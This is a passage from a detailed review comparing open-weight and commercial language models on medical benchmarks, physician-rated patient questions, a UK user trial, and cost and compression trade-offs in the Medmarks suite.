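Medical training probably didn't cause the medical models' failure. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, also scored 0, and its accuracy on the benchmark's criteria (6.4%) fell within their range (5.5% to 8.9%). Most of the medical models had been trained on exam-style questions or reasoning problems, which give a model little practice in asking for missing information.

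Wang and colleagues used rubric-based reinforcement learning to teach such behaviour to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model with 4 billion weights. Their method, first published in October 2025, resembles the one Baichuan used for its larger models and works as follows:

1. Take a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and cut it off just before one of the doctor's replies.
2. Search HealthBench for similar conversations and criteria, leaving out everything in HealthBench Hard.
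3. Have DeepSeek-R1 use these as examples to write about twelve new criteria for this conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points.
4. Have the model in training write eight replies.
5. Have a larger Qwen3 model check every reply against every criterion, and add up the points for the criteria each reply meets. The total is the reply's reward.
6. Adjust the weights so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

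The size of the adjustment depends on the reply's advantage,

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where R is the reward. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are four replies with rewards of 14, 10, 6 and 2. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation about 4.5, so the advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. If all the replies earn the same reward, there is nothing to learn from them, and the software skips the conversation.

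The model learns only which of its own replies earned more points. It never sees the criteria or a correct reply. The table shows the model's scores on HealthBench Hard before and after training, as judged by GPT-4.1, along with GPT-4.1's own scores.

| | Qwen3-4B before training | After 2,082 conversations | After about 28,000 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 | 13.2 |
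| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| Context awareness | 0.0 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 70.6 |

The small model's final overall score was almost three times GPT-4.1's, although GPT-4.1 almost certainly has more medical knowledge. The small model's gap to GPT-5's published 46.2% shrank from 39 points to 9. Completeness and context awareness, which depend heavily on what a model mentions or asks, rose most. Instruction following barely changed, and communication got worse. The team attributes a similar pattern on a 200-conversation subset to longer, more cautious replies. In one training run, the average reply grew from about 560 tokens to 2,288.

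It is unclear whether the model learned any medicine. Its accuracy score rose by 7.7 points after the first 2,082 conversations, but by only 1.3 points on the 200-conversation subset. A longer reply can score higher on accuracy just by stating more of what the model already knew.

An experiment with different judges is better evidence that behaviour changed more than knowledge. When the 4-billion-weight model judged its own replies during training, its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 7.2% to 13.6%, even though the judge had no facts that the model lacked. With the larger Qwen3 judge, the score reached 17.9%. In both cases, though, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the criteria, which contain medical knowledge and could have reinforced correct facts that the small model had previously produced only occasionally.

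One of the team's examples shows how hard it is to tell a lack of medical knowledge from a failure to follow instructions. A clinician asks the model to rewrite the note "patient is depressed" and supply a diagnostic code. Before training, the model rewrote the note but ignored the request for a code. After training, it also gave the correct code, F32.9. It is unclear from the first reply whether the model already knew the code. Asking for the code alone would have settled this.

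Wang and colleagues argue that training did more than make good replies more frequent. They drew 40 replies per conversation from each model, and the trained model met criteria that the original rarely met even once in 40 tries. But they ran this check on the 2,082 training conversations, so some of the difference may come from practice on those cases. Fine-tuning the same small model to imitate replies written by Baichuan-M2 also raised its score on the 200-conversation subset, by 6.3 points compared with 11.1 for rubric training, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

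The five models' zeros on HealthBench Hard are therefore weak evidence of how much medicine they know. The team thinks medical knowledge helps once training connects it to concrete behaviour. Starting rubric training from a model already trained to imitate Baichuan-M2 raised the final score from 20.2% to 25.2%, which supports this view.

### Larger and newer models

Meditron's failure rates come from a 2023 base model under a ten-token limit and should not be expected of a current instruction-tuned model. The merging results cover only models with 8 billion weights. The zeros on HealthBench Hard depend on the models' age as well as their size, since the newer Qwen3-4B, with about half as many weights, scored 7.0% before any rubric training.

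Larger models can also lose instruction following after medical training, as Lingshu did at 32 billion weights. Commercial models also make format errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the required format in 86.5% of responses on Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, less often than ClinFusion.

The decomposition limits how much unreadable answers can matter for the leading open-weight models of 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 95.2% on MedQA in the KMed team's test, so at most 4.8% of its answers there were unreadable. If the same share were unreadable on MedXpertQA, its accuracy would rise from 51.4% across all answers to 54% among readable ones, still 17 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Nearly all of that difference comes from wrong answers, unless GLM-5.2 failed to give a valid option far more often on the harder exam.

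## Patients' questions: doctors' ratings and a trial with users

HealthBench uses invented conversations, and its rubrics may not cover faults that the rubric writers did not foresee. Several research groups have instead asked clinicians to mark any faults they found in models' answers to the kind of questions patients ask, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" or "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" A team at Oxford also tested whether people made better decisions after consulting a model.

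### Physicians' ratings of 222 questions

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024 (*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, 2025). They took 91 from a Google collection of common health searches and gathered the other 131 in the same way to cover children's and women's health. The commercial models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, and all but 15 of its answers came from version 3.1.

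All four models belong to the same generation, but some were not their makers' strongest. Meta also had the 405-billion-weight Llama that matched GPT-4 on diagnostic cases, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the lighter of Google's two main models. The team typed each question into the public websites without adding instructions, so the results apply to the services patients use. Someone running Llama on their own computer might get different answers.

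Fifteen licensed physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which model had written them. One physician graded all four answers to a given question, so a strict grader affected every model equally. The physicians labeled an answer acceptable if it was as good as a written reply from a board-certified specialist, and problematic otherwise. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5.

| Model | Type | Problematic answers | Share | Mean rating |
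|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | commercial | 48 | 21.6% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | commercial | 61 | 27.5% | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | commercial | 70 | 31.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | open-weight | 96 | 43.2% | 3.38 |

Llama gave twice as many problematic answers as Claude. Its rate of problematic answers was significantly higher than Claude's and Gemini's, but not quite significantly higher than GPT-4o's (P = 0.065 after correction for six comparisons). On the 1-to-5 ratings, Llama scored significantly lower than all three commercial models.

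The P value of 0.065 is probably too high. The test treated the models' results as independent samples, although all four models answered the same questions and tended to fail on the same ones (correlations between models were 0.26 to 0.38). A test that accounted for this overlap would give a P value of about 0.02 or lower for Llama and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 9.9-point deficit to Claude, which is almost as large as Llama's 11.7-point deficit to GPT-4o, would also be statistically significant.

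The pattern was different for unsafe answers, those that could harm a patient who followed them. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 13.5% of questions, Llama to 13.1% and Claude to 5.0%. Claude was significantly safer than both other models, but GPT-4o, also a commercial model, was practically tied with the open-weight Llama.

The unsafe answers that Draelos and colleagues found included advice to give babies water, which several chatbots gave in response to several questions. Infants under six months should not drink water because it can dilute the salts in their blood enough to kill them. When asked how to clear mucus from a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water, warm soup or herbal tea without asking the child's age.

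The faults that physicians noted help explain Llama's larger share of problematic answers. Llama included false, outdated or otherwise problematic content more than three times as often as Claude, and its writing was significantly worse than Claude's and Gemini's. Each of the four models left important information out of 18% to 22% of its answers. The most common fault was failing to ask the patient a necessary question, but the models did not differ significantly on this, so incorrect medical content accounts for more of the gap.

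### Three patient-education studies

Many smaller studies test chatbots on questions about a single disease. Three from 2026 compare an open-weight DeepSeek model with ChatGPT, and the ranking of the two differs from study to study.

In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) took 20 questions about the skin disease rosacea from Quora. They collected answers from the free versions of the three chatbots in December 2025, and one dermatologist graded them without seeing the models' names. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored significantly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on accuracy, reliability and overall quality, but did not differ significantly from ChatGPT-5.2 on any of these measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also trailed two open-weight models on HealthBench in Moonshot's table.

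Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots with 108 questions about heart failure in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*. Two reviewers compared every answer with the US heart failure guideline and other clinical evidence. They counted an answer as containing a hallucination if at least one clinically meaningful statement contradicted the evidence, lacked support, applied too broadly or could mislead a patient. DeepSeek had the fewest such answers with 6, followed by ChatGPT with 8, Microsoft's Copilot with 10 and Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, with 16. None of the errors was severe enough to encourage clearly unsafe action.

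The heart failure study appeared in October 2026, but the models it compares wrote their answers between 1 and 5 August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5. The models were therefore more than a year old at publication.

The newest models appear in a study of vitamin D deficiency in children. In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put 44 parents' questions to ChatGPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and three other chatbots in May 2026, and five healthcare professionals graded the answers. ChatGPT scored higher than DeepSeek on accuracy and information quality but lower on empathy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest on most of the quality measures, so a leading company's commercial model again ranked below an open-weight one.

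| Topic | Measure | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosacea | modified DISCERN, 8 to 40 | 31.95 | 31.45 | no |
| Rosacea | accuracy, 1 to 5 | 4.40 | 4.35 | no |
| Heart failure (treatment and self-care) | modified DISCERN, 1 to 5 | 4.36 | 3.88 | yes |
| Heart failure | answers with a hallucination | 5.6% | 7.4% | no |
| Vitamin D | DISCERN, 16 to 80 | 65.5 | 69.6 | yes |
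| Vitamin D | accuracy, 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | yes |
| Vitamin D | empathy, 1 to 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | yes |

The vitamin D figures are medians and the other scores are means. DeepSeek never scored significantly higher than ChatGPT on measures of correctness, and it scored lower in the most recent study. Its only significant lead in information quality was on heart failure, measured with a version of DISCERN, which does not assess correctness directly.

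### What DISCERN measures

DISCERN is a questionnaire for judging written information about treatment choices. Researchers developed it in the 1990s for leaflets and similar material. A rater scores 16 items from 1 to 5, for a total between 16 and 80. The items include whether the text has clear aims, names and dates its sources, presents the options in a balanced way, points to further help and mentions areas of uncertainty. A total of 50 or more counts as good.

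DISCERN's questions are mostly about presentation and sourcing. A chatbot answer that tells a parent to give a baby a very large weekly dose of vitamin D might poison the child, but it could still earn a high score if it states its purpose, compares the alternatives, lists dated sources and acknowledges disagreement among experts. "Take the baby to hospital now" would score badly even if it were the right answer to a parent's question. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is why they checked facts separately.

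DeepSeek's advantage on heart failure may come partly from the format of its answers. They more often gave stepwise explanations with practical recommendations and safety warnings, which earn points on DISCERN. This format can make an answer more useful to a patient, but it is not evidence of greater knowledge about heart failure.

A chatbot's list of references looks reliable whether or not the references exist. After each rosacea answer, Uçar and colleagues asked the chatbot for its sources and looked them up. Claude named no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek always supplied references, but in answers where the team found invented ones, they made up 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's list and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's. A rater who doesn't look up the references would prefer ChatGPT and DeepSeek, even though they invented more references than Claude.

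The scores also can't be compared across studies, because the vitamin D study used all 16 items, the heart failure study averaged 12 and the rosacea study added up 8. The same underlying difference between DeepSeek and ChatGPT could therefore look different in two studies.

### Sample size, prompts and web search

Serious errors are fairly rare, so small studies can seldom show that one model is safer than another. Among the 44 vitamin D questions, unsafe answers ranged from 2 for ChatGPT to 6 for ByteDance's Doubao, and the five chatbots did not differ significantly. With 44 questions, a study can reliably detect an increase in unsafe answers from 5% to about 25%, but not much less. Detecting an increase from 5% to 13%, the difference between Claude and Llama in the physicians' study, takes about 200. (Both estimates treat the models' errors as independent.)

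*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a study of diabetic nerve pain, has the same limitation. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for ChatGPT to 15% for Doubao, but this difference between two commercial models was not significant either. On heart failure, DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT was two answers out of 108. Confirming a lead of that size would take more than 800 questions if the models' errors overlapped as much in the larger test.

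In all three patient-education studies, each chatbot answered each question only once. Chatbots word their answers differently each time, and a warning can appear in one and be missing from the next, so a second run could change a ranking that depends on a few answers.

The instructions also differed. Shi and colleagues told every chatbot to say clearly when a child needed medical evaluation or urgent care. The chatbots in the physicians' study got no such reminder, and missing emergency advice was one of the faults found in their answers. The share of unsafe answers on vitamin D, 9.1% across all five chatbots, might have been higher without the reminder.

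Web search complicates the comparison further. A chatbot with search can find a recent guideline and cite a real page, which should improve both its accuracy and its DISCERN score, but it can also repeat a poor source. In the heart failure study, Perplexity and Copilot, which searched the web, made more errors than DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which did not. Search may not have caused the extra errors, since the underlying models also differed, so the ranking reflects the quality of both the model and its search system. The rosacea study had search off for all three chatbots, so it is a cleaner comparison of the models.

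### WHBench

Of these comparisons, *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, April 2026) tested the most models. It gave 22 models 47 questions on women's health, covering topics such as fertility, contraception and menopause. Each question targets a known type of error, such as an outdated threshold or a wrong dose. One is about folic acid in pregnancy, when women taking the epilepsy drug valproate need a different dose from other women. Four to six clinicians wrote reference answers to each question.

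The models answered every question three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the answers against 23 criteria, with heavier penalties for failures of safety than for failures of format. Raw totals run from −58 to 92, and the published score converts them to a percentage:

score = (raw total + 58) / 150 × 100

An answer whose rewards and penalties cancel out therefore scores 38.7%, not zero. Several of the Llama models scored around or below that level.

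An answer counted towards the harm rate if it contained unsafe advice or left out something needed for safety. This definition is broad, and the judge marked a criterion as failed unless the answer clearly met it, so the harm rates are much higher than the shares of unsafe answers in the physicians' study. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Type | Score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
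| Claude Opus 4.6 | commercial | 72.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | commercial | 67.1% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | commercial | 66.8% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | commercial | 64.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open-weight | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | open-weight | 60.2% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 52.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | commercial | 44.6% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open-weight | 42.1% | 83.7% |
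| Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | 36.1% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | commercial | 35.3% | 90.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10.8 points higher overall than DeepSeek V3.2. In harm rates, the gap is 17.7 points between the best commercial model and Mistral Large, which did better than DeepSeek on this measure. Without the Claude models, the gap in overall scores would fall to 5.5 points, and Mistral Large would have the lowest harm rate in the test. GPT-5.4 scored higher than both DeepSeek and Mistral Large but also had a higher harm rate than either, so the overall score is a poor guide to safety.

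Maurya and colleagues place DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large in a "frontier" category with the commercial models. Their "open-source" category contains only Llama models and Nemotron 70B, NVIDIA's adaptation of Llama. These five models average 38.1%, with harm rates of 84% to 89%. A reader who took that category to represent all open-weight models would greatly overestimate the gap. Age explains much of the low scores, since the commercial GPT-4o, from the same year as Llama 3.1, did little better.

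The Nemotron version they tested, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct, is a general assistant. Its low score therefore can't show whether medical fine-tuning helps, although they cite the score as a sign that it does not yet help.

The Claude judge may have favoured Claude's answers, although it ranked the older Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 only 14th and 15th. A second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.92) but gave the same rating (correct, partly correct or incorrect) as the Claude judge to only 52% of individual answers. The harm rates are also imprecise because they come from only 47 questions. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large is only just significant if the three answers to each question count as one observation.

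Gemini 2.5 Pro's score looks anomalous, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points higher. The test limited each output to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut some of Pro's answers short.

WHBench told the models to answer as specialist physicians without asking clarifying questions. This makes the answers easier to grade, but it means the benchmark doesn't test the skill that physicians in the 222-question study most often found lacking.

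### The Oxford trial

All these studies grade what a model writes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,298 adults in the UK to test whether a better answer leads to a better decision. Each participant read about a medical problem as if it were their own, decided what kind of care to seek and named the conditions that might explain it.

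Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere, or a control group. Participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and trusted health websites. Those given a model could not tell which one they had. Each group completed 600 scenarios between August and October 2024.

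Llama 3 and Command R+ are both open-weight, so the trial compares one commercial model with two open-weight ones. Cohere released Command R+'s weights for non-commercial use, but the researchers ran the model through Cohere's own service with web search.

The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models told participants.

| Model | Type | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one to participants | Chose the right course of action, alone |
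|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | commercial | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | open-weight | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | open-weight | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants did far worse than the models they consulted. In each of the three chatbot groups, they named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, the control group did so in 47% of cases, a statistically significant difference. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time.

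On its own, GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 15.9 points in choosing a course of action, but this lead disappeared when participants used the models. The published test statistics imply that the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups were both within about 2 points of the control group, and so no more than about 3 points apart. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 8 points between two groups. It would probably have shown the full 16-point lead if participants had benefited from it, but it could have missed a small remaining lead.

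Participants who used Command R+ may have listed slightly fewer relevant conditions than those who used GPT-4o or Llama. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.42 to 0.54 relevant conditions per case for GPT-4o users, 0.39 to 0.50 for Llama users and 0.34 to 0.43 for Command R+ users. The intervals for GPT-4o and Llama mostly overlap. Command R+ had nevertheless mentioned a relevant condition to its users at least as often as the other two models had.

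### Where the answers got lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed for a correct answer, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with the gallstones scenario who did not mention how severe the pain was, where it was or how often it came. Those omissions would have made it hard for any of the three models to answer correctly.

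The models also made errors. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were correct.

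The team also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard test, and the scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o did not predict participants' results well either. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult.

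### The practical weight of a gap

A gap between two models matters less to the public if users miss much of the correct advice. In the trial, participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. If half of any improvement were lost in the same way, a 10-point gap between two models' answers would shrink to 5 points in their users' conclusions. It would shrink further if the better model depended on details that users leave out.

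This argument has limits. All three models named conditions almost perfectly when given the full scenario, so the trial could not test how a large gap in diagnostic ability would affect users. GPT-4o's lead in choosing a course of action rests on only ten scenarios, all about common conditions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to do so.

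The result also does not extend to every use of a model. A doctor can summarize a case properly and recognize a poor suggestion, and hospital software can pass on the whole record. Less information is lost in those settings, so more of the gap measured in benchmarks should remain. The physicians' study also suggests that some errors matter however well the patient communicates. For example, a parent who is advised to give a newborn water can understand the advice correctly and harm the child by following it.

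Newer models may miss less information because they ask users for it. OpenAI told The Star that its current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. If commercial models improve at this faster than open-weight ones, users could face a gap that exam scores would not show. Open-weight models could also improve faster, since rubric training greatly raised even a small open-weight model's HealthBench score for context awareness.

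Comparable trials of newer models with members of the public are hard to find. One of the trial's researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions point to the same problems. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the details to produce 960 responses. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It received complete written cases, so this figure does not include mistakes patients might make when describing their symptoms.

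## Medmarks: model size, compression and medical training

The largest open-weight models need a rack of expensive processors, so many users, including hospitals, have to choose a smaller or compressed model. The gap in answer quality between their model and commercial ones depends on that choice. The broadest test of such choices is *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 public benchmarks from the medical AI company Sophont and its partners. The results published in May 2026 cover 61 models in 71 configurations, which differ in reasoning effort or numerical precision.

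Seventeen of the benchmarks are verifiable, meaning that a program can check the answers. They include exam questions, medical calculations, diagnostic codes and searches for facts in long patient files. The other 13 are open-ended and include HealthBench, writing clinical notes and treatment plans, and tasks in a simulated records system. Language models graded these answers, usually OpenAI's GPT-5 mini paired with a small Google or xAI model.

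Small models and medical models often ignored the required answer format, so the grading program accepted the letter, the text of the option or both. Format failures should therefore matter less here than in stricter tests.

### How the win rate works

Warner and colleagues rank models by a weighted win rate. Suppose model A competes with models B and C on two benchmarks, and the first has twice the weight of the second. On the first, A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 90% with C, an average of 80%. On the second, it wins 40% and 60%, an average of 50%. Its weighted win rate is

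(2 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.50) / 3 = 0.70

If C is removed from the comparison, A's win rate falls to (2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.40) / 3 = 0.60, although A's answers haven't changed. The average win rate across all the models is always 0.5, because every win for one model counts as a loss for another.

The published win rates lie close together. On the verifiable part, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest, 0.663, and Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest models, has 0.321. If models were compared only once per benchmark, a model near the bottom would win almost nothing, so the comparisons are probably made at a finer level than whole benchmarks. If so, small differences in win rate can reflect sizeable differences in accuracy.

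### The gap on each part

The table shows some of the models that took both parts.

| Model | Type | Verifiable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | commercial | 0.663 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.1 | commercial | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | commercial | 0.626 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2 | commercial | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| GLM 4.7 | open-weight | 0.620 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | open-weight | 0.603 | 0.516 |
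| Baichuan-M3 | open-weight, medical | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | open-weight | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Baichuan-M2 | open-weight, medical | 0.552 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3 8B | open-weight | 0.502 | 0.363 |

On the verifiable part, Gemini 3 Pro leads GLM 4.7 by 0.043, about an eighth of its lead over Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 leads GLM 4.7 by only 0.004, which is effectively a tie.

On the open-ended part, GPT-5.2 leads Baichuan-M3 by 0.071. The two columns are not on the same scale, because only twelve models, most of them strong, took the open-ended part. The rankings can still be compared, and they differ a lot. Gemini 3 Pro drops from first place to eighth, behind four open-weight models, and GLM 4.7 drops to ninth. As on HealthBench and LiveMedBench, the commercial lead in free-text answers comes from an OpenAI model.

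Self-preference may have added to that lead, since an OpenAI model graded nearly every open-ended test. But it can't fully explain the ranking, because Gemini 3 Pro did badly even though Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the other judge on some of the tests.

Two design choices affect the gap in opposite directions. Warner and colleagues ran the commercial models at their default settings, which meant medium reasoning effort for GPT-5.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these models could probably have done better. They ran the open-weight models on a single machine with up to eight NVIDIA H100 processors. They tested no DeepSeek or Kimi models, the largest of which might have narrowed the gap.

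### The gap at each model size

The gap is wider for users with fewer than eight H100s. The table shows the average verifiable win rate for each size class, the best open-weight model in that class, and how far that model is behind Gemini 3 Pro.

| Size class | Weights | Average | Best open-weight model | Win rate | Gap to Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | under 7 billion | 0.373 | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.489 | 0.174 |
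| Small | 7 to 19 billion | 0.455 | Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | 0.537 | 0.126 |
| Medium | 20 to 40 billion | 0.502 | Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.559 | 0.104 |
| Large | over 40 billion | 0.546 | GLM 4.7 | 0.620 | 0.043 |
| Commercial | – | 0.645 | – | – | – |

The gap is four times as wide for someone who can only run a tiny model as for someone who can run GLM 4.7. The class averages are approximate. For example, the five commercial models' individual win rates average 0.637, slightly below the published class average of 0.645.

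Model size matters most on questions of pure recall. On the easy questions about diagnostic codes, large models averaged 94.5% and tiny models 41.4%. Having the facts in front of them helped the tiny models. On LongHealth, where the answer is somewhere in a long patient file, they scored 57% to 70%, compared with about 87% for large models. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the exams, models of every size did badly, with large models scoring about 29% and tiny ones 15%.

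The number of weights is only a rough guide to quality. Qwen3 14B scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (0.537 against 0.536) with a fifth of the weights. Hermes 4 70B scored 0.485, slightly below Qwen3 4B Thinking, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

### Longer answers and their cost

Open-weight models often generate more text to reach a similar score. GLM 4.7 produced about 2,700 tokens per question, including its reasoning, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each produced fewer than 500. A model that costs a fifth as much per token saves nothing if it generates five times as many tokens. The 2,048-token limit in MedPRMBench, the test with the unusually wide gap on MedQA, would have cut off GLM 4.7's average answer.

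Gemini 3 Pro, which led on the verifiable part, and Grok 4 also produced very long reasoning. Each cost roughly ten times as much per question as the other commercial models.

Warner and colleagues estimated the cost of running the open-weight models by assuming a price of $2 per H100 hour. These are some of the totals for the whole verifiable part.

| Model | H100 hours | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
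| GLM 4.7 | 469 | $937 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 403 | $806 | 0.603 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 241 | $482 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 39 | $78 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 29 | $58 | 0.559 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 5.5 | $11 | 0.577 |

GLM 4.7 cost 85 times as much as gpt-oss-120b at medium effort and had a win rate 0.043 higher. At 0.77 cents per question, it also cost more than GPT-5.1, the cheapest commercial model, which scored higher. The team did not tune the software for each model, so tuning could lower these costs. But the estimate counts only the hours when processors are in use, and a hospital also pays for its processors when they are idle.

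Extra reasoning improves accuracy somewhat. Raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort lifted its win rate from 0.552 to 0.587, and gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.482 to 0.536. Models also tended to write more on the questions they got wrong. Since higher effort improved results overall, hard questions probably cause both the long answers and the errors.

### What quantization costs

Memory is often the tightest limit on which model a user can run. The weights alone need about

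memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight, 30 GB at 8 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits, plus some working memory. Warner and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3 30B at each precision. The Instruct version answers without extended reasoning.

| Precision | Memory for the weights | Instruct | Thinking |
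|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 60 GB | 0.532 | 0.559 |
| 8-bit, official version | 30 GB | 0.531 | 0.560 |
| 8-bit, community version | 30 GB | 0.532 | 0.559 |
| 4-bit, community version | 15 GB | 0.525 | 0.531 |

Compressing a model to 8 bits, which halves its memory, did not measurably lower its score. The best score for any open-weight model, GLM 4.7's, came from an 8-bit version. At 4 bits, the Instruct version's score fell by 0.006, with small drops on most of the benchmarks. The Thinking version's printed 4-bit score is 0.531, a drop of 0.028, but this is probably a misprint, because the paper ranks the model between two others that scored 0.551 and 0.541. If so, the true drop is between 0.008 and 0.018.

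Compressing a large model is therefore usually a better use of memory than running a small one at full precision. Qwen3 30B Thinking at 4 bits takes up about the same space as Qwen3 8B at 16 bits, and even with the lower figure it scores higher, 0.531 to 0.502. These results cover one model. Smaller models tend to lose more quality at 4 bits, and any model loses more at 3 or 2 bits.

### What medical training added

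Medmarks compares each of its six medical models with the general model it came from. The figures are win rates on the verifiable part of Medmarks.

| General model | Medical model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | +0.057 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.321 | 0.376 | +0.055 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | +0.041 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 | +0.035 |
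| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 | +0.052 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 | −0.005 |

Five of the six medical models scored higher than their base models. Medmarks left out older medical models as outdated, so its table provides little evidence about medical training in general. Baichuan-M2's gain also can't be attributed to medical training alone, because Baichuan trained the model to reason at length as well. Qwen3 30B Thinking, a newer general model of about the same size, scored slightly higher than M2.

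Medical training did not improve the strongest general model, Qwen3 235B, on verifiable questions. On the open-ended part, the medically trained version, Baichuan-M3, scored 0.568 against 0.516 for Qwen3 235B. Some of this gain may come from M3's training on rubrics like those of HealthBench, one of the open-ended tests. M3 also cost 40% less to run because its reasoning was shorter. Warner and colleagues expect further medical training to improve the best general models, but M3's score on verifiable questions is a reason to doubt this.

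Google's MedGemma models show how much a medically trained model's score depends on the model it was built from. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma an open source AI model suite for medical applications* gives their MedQA scores as 64.4% for the 4-billion-weight model, up from 50.7% for plain Gemma, and 87.7% for the 27-billion-weight model, up from 74.9%. According to Google's announcement, *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025), the larger model came within 3 points of DeepSeek-R1 on that exam at about a tenth of the running cost. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes both sizes as highly competitive with open models of similar size. In Medmarks, however, MedGemma 27B only ties with Qwen3 8B, a general model with less than a third of the weights. Medical training raised Gemma 3 27B's score by 0.041, but Qwen3 30B Thinking scored 0.098 higher than the original Gemma.

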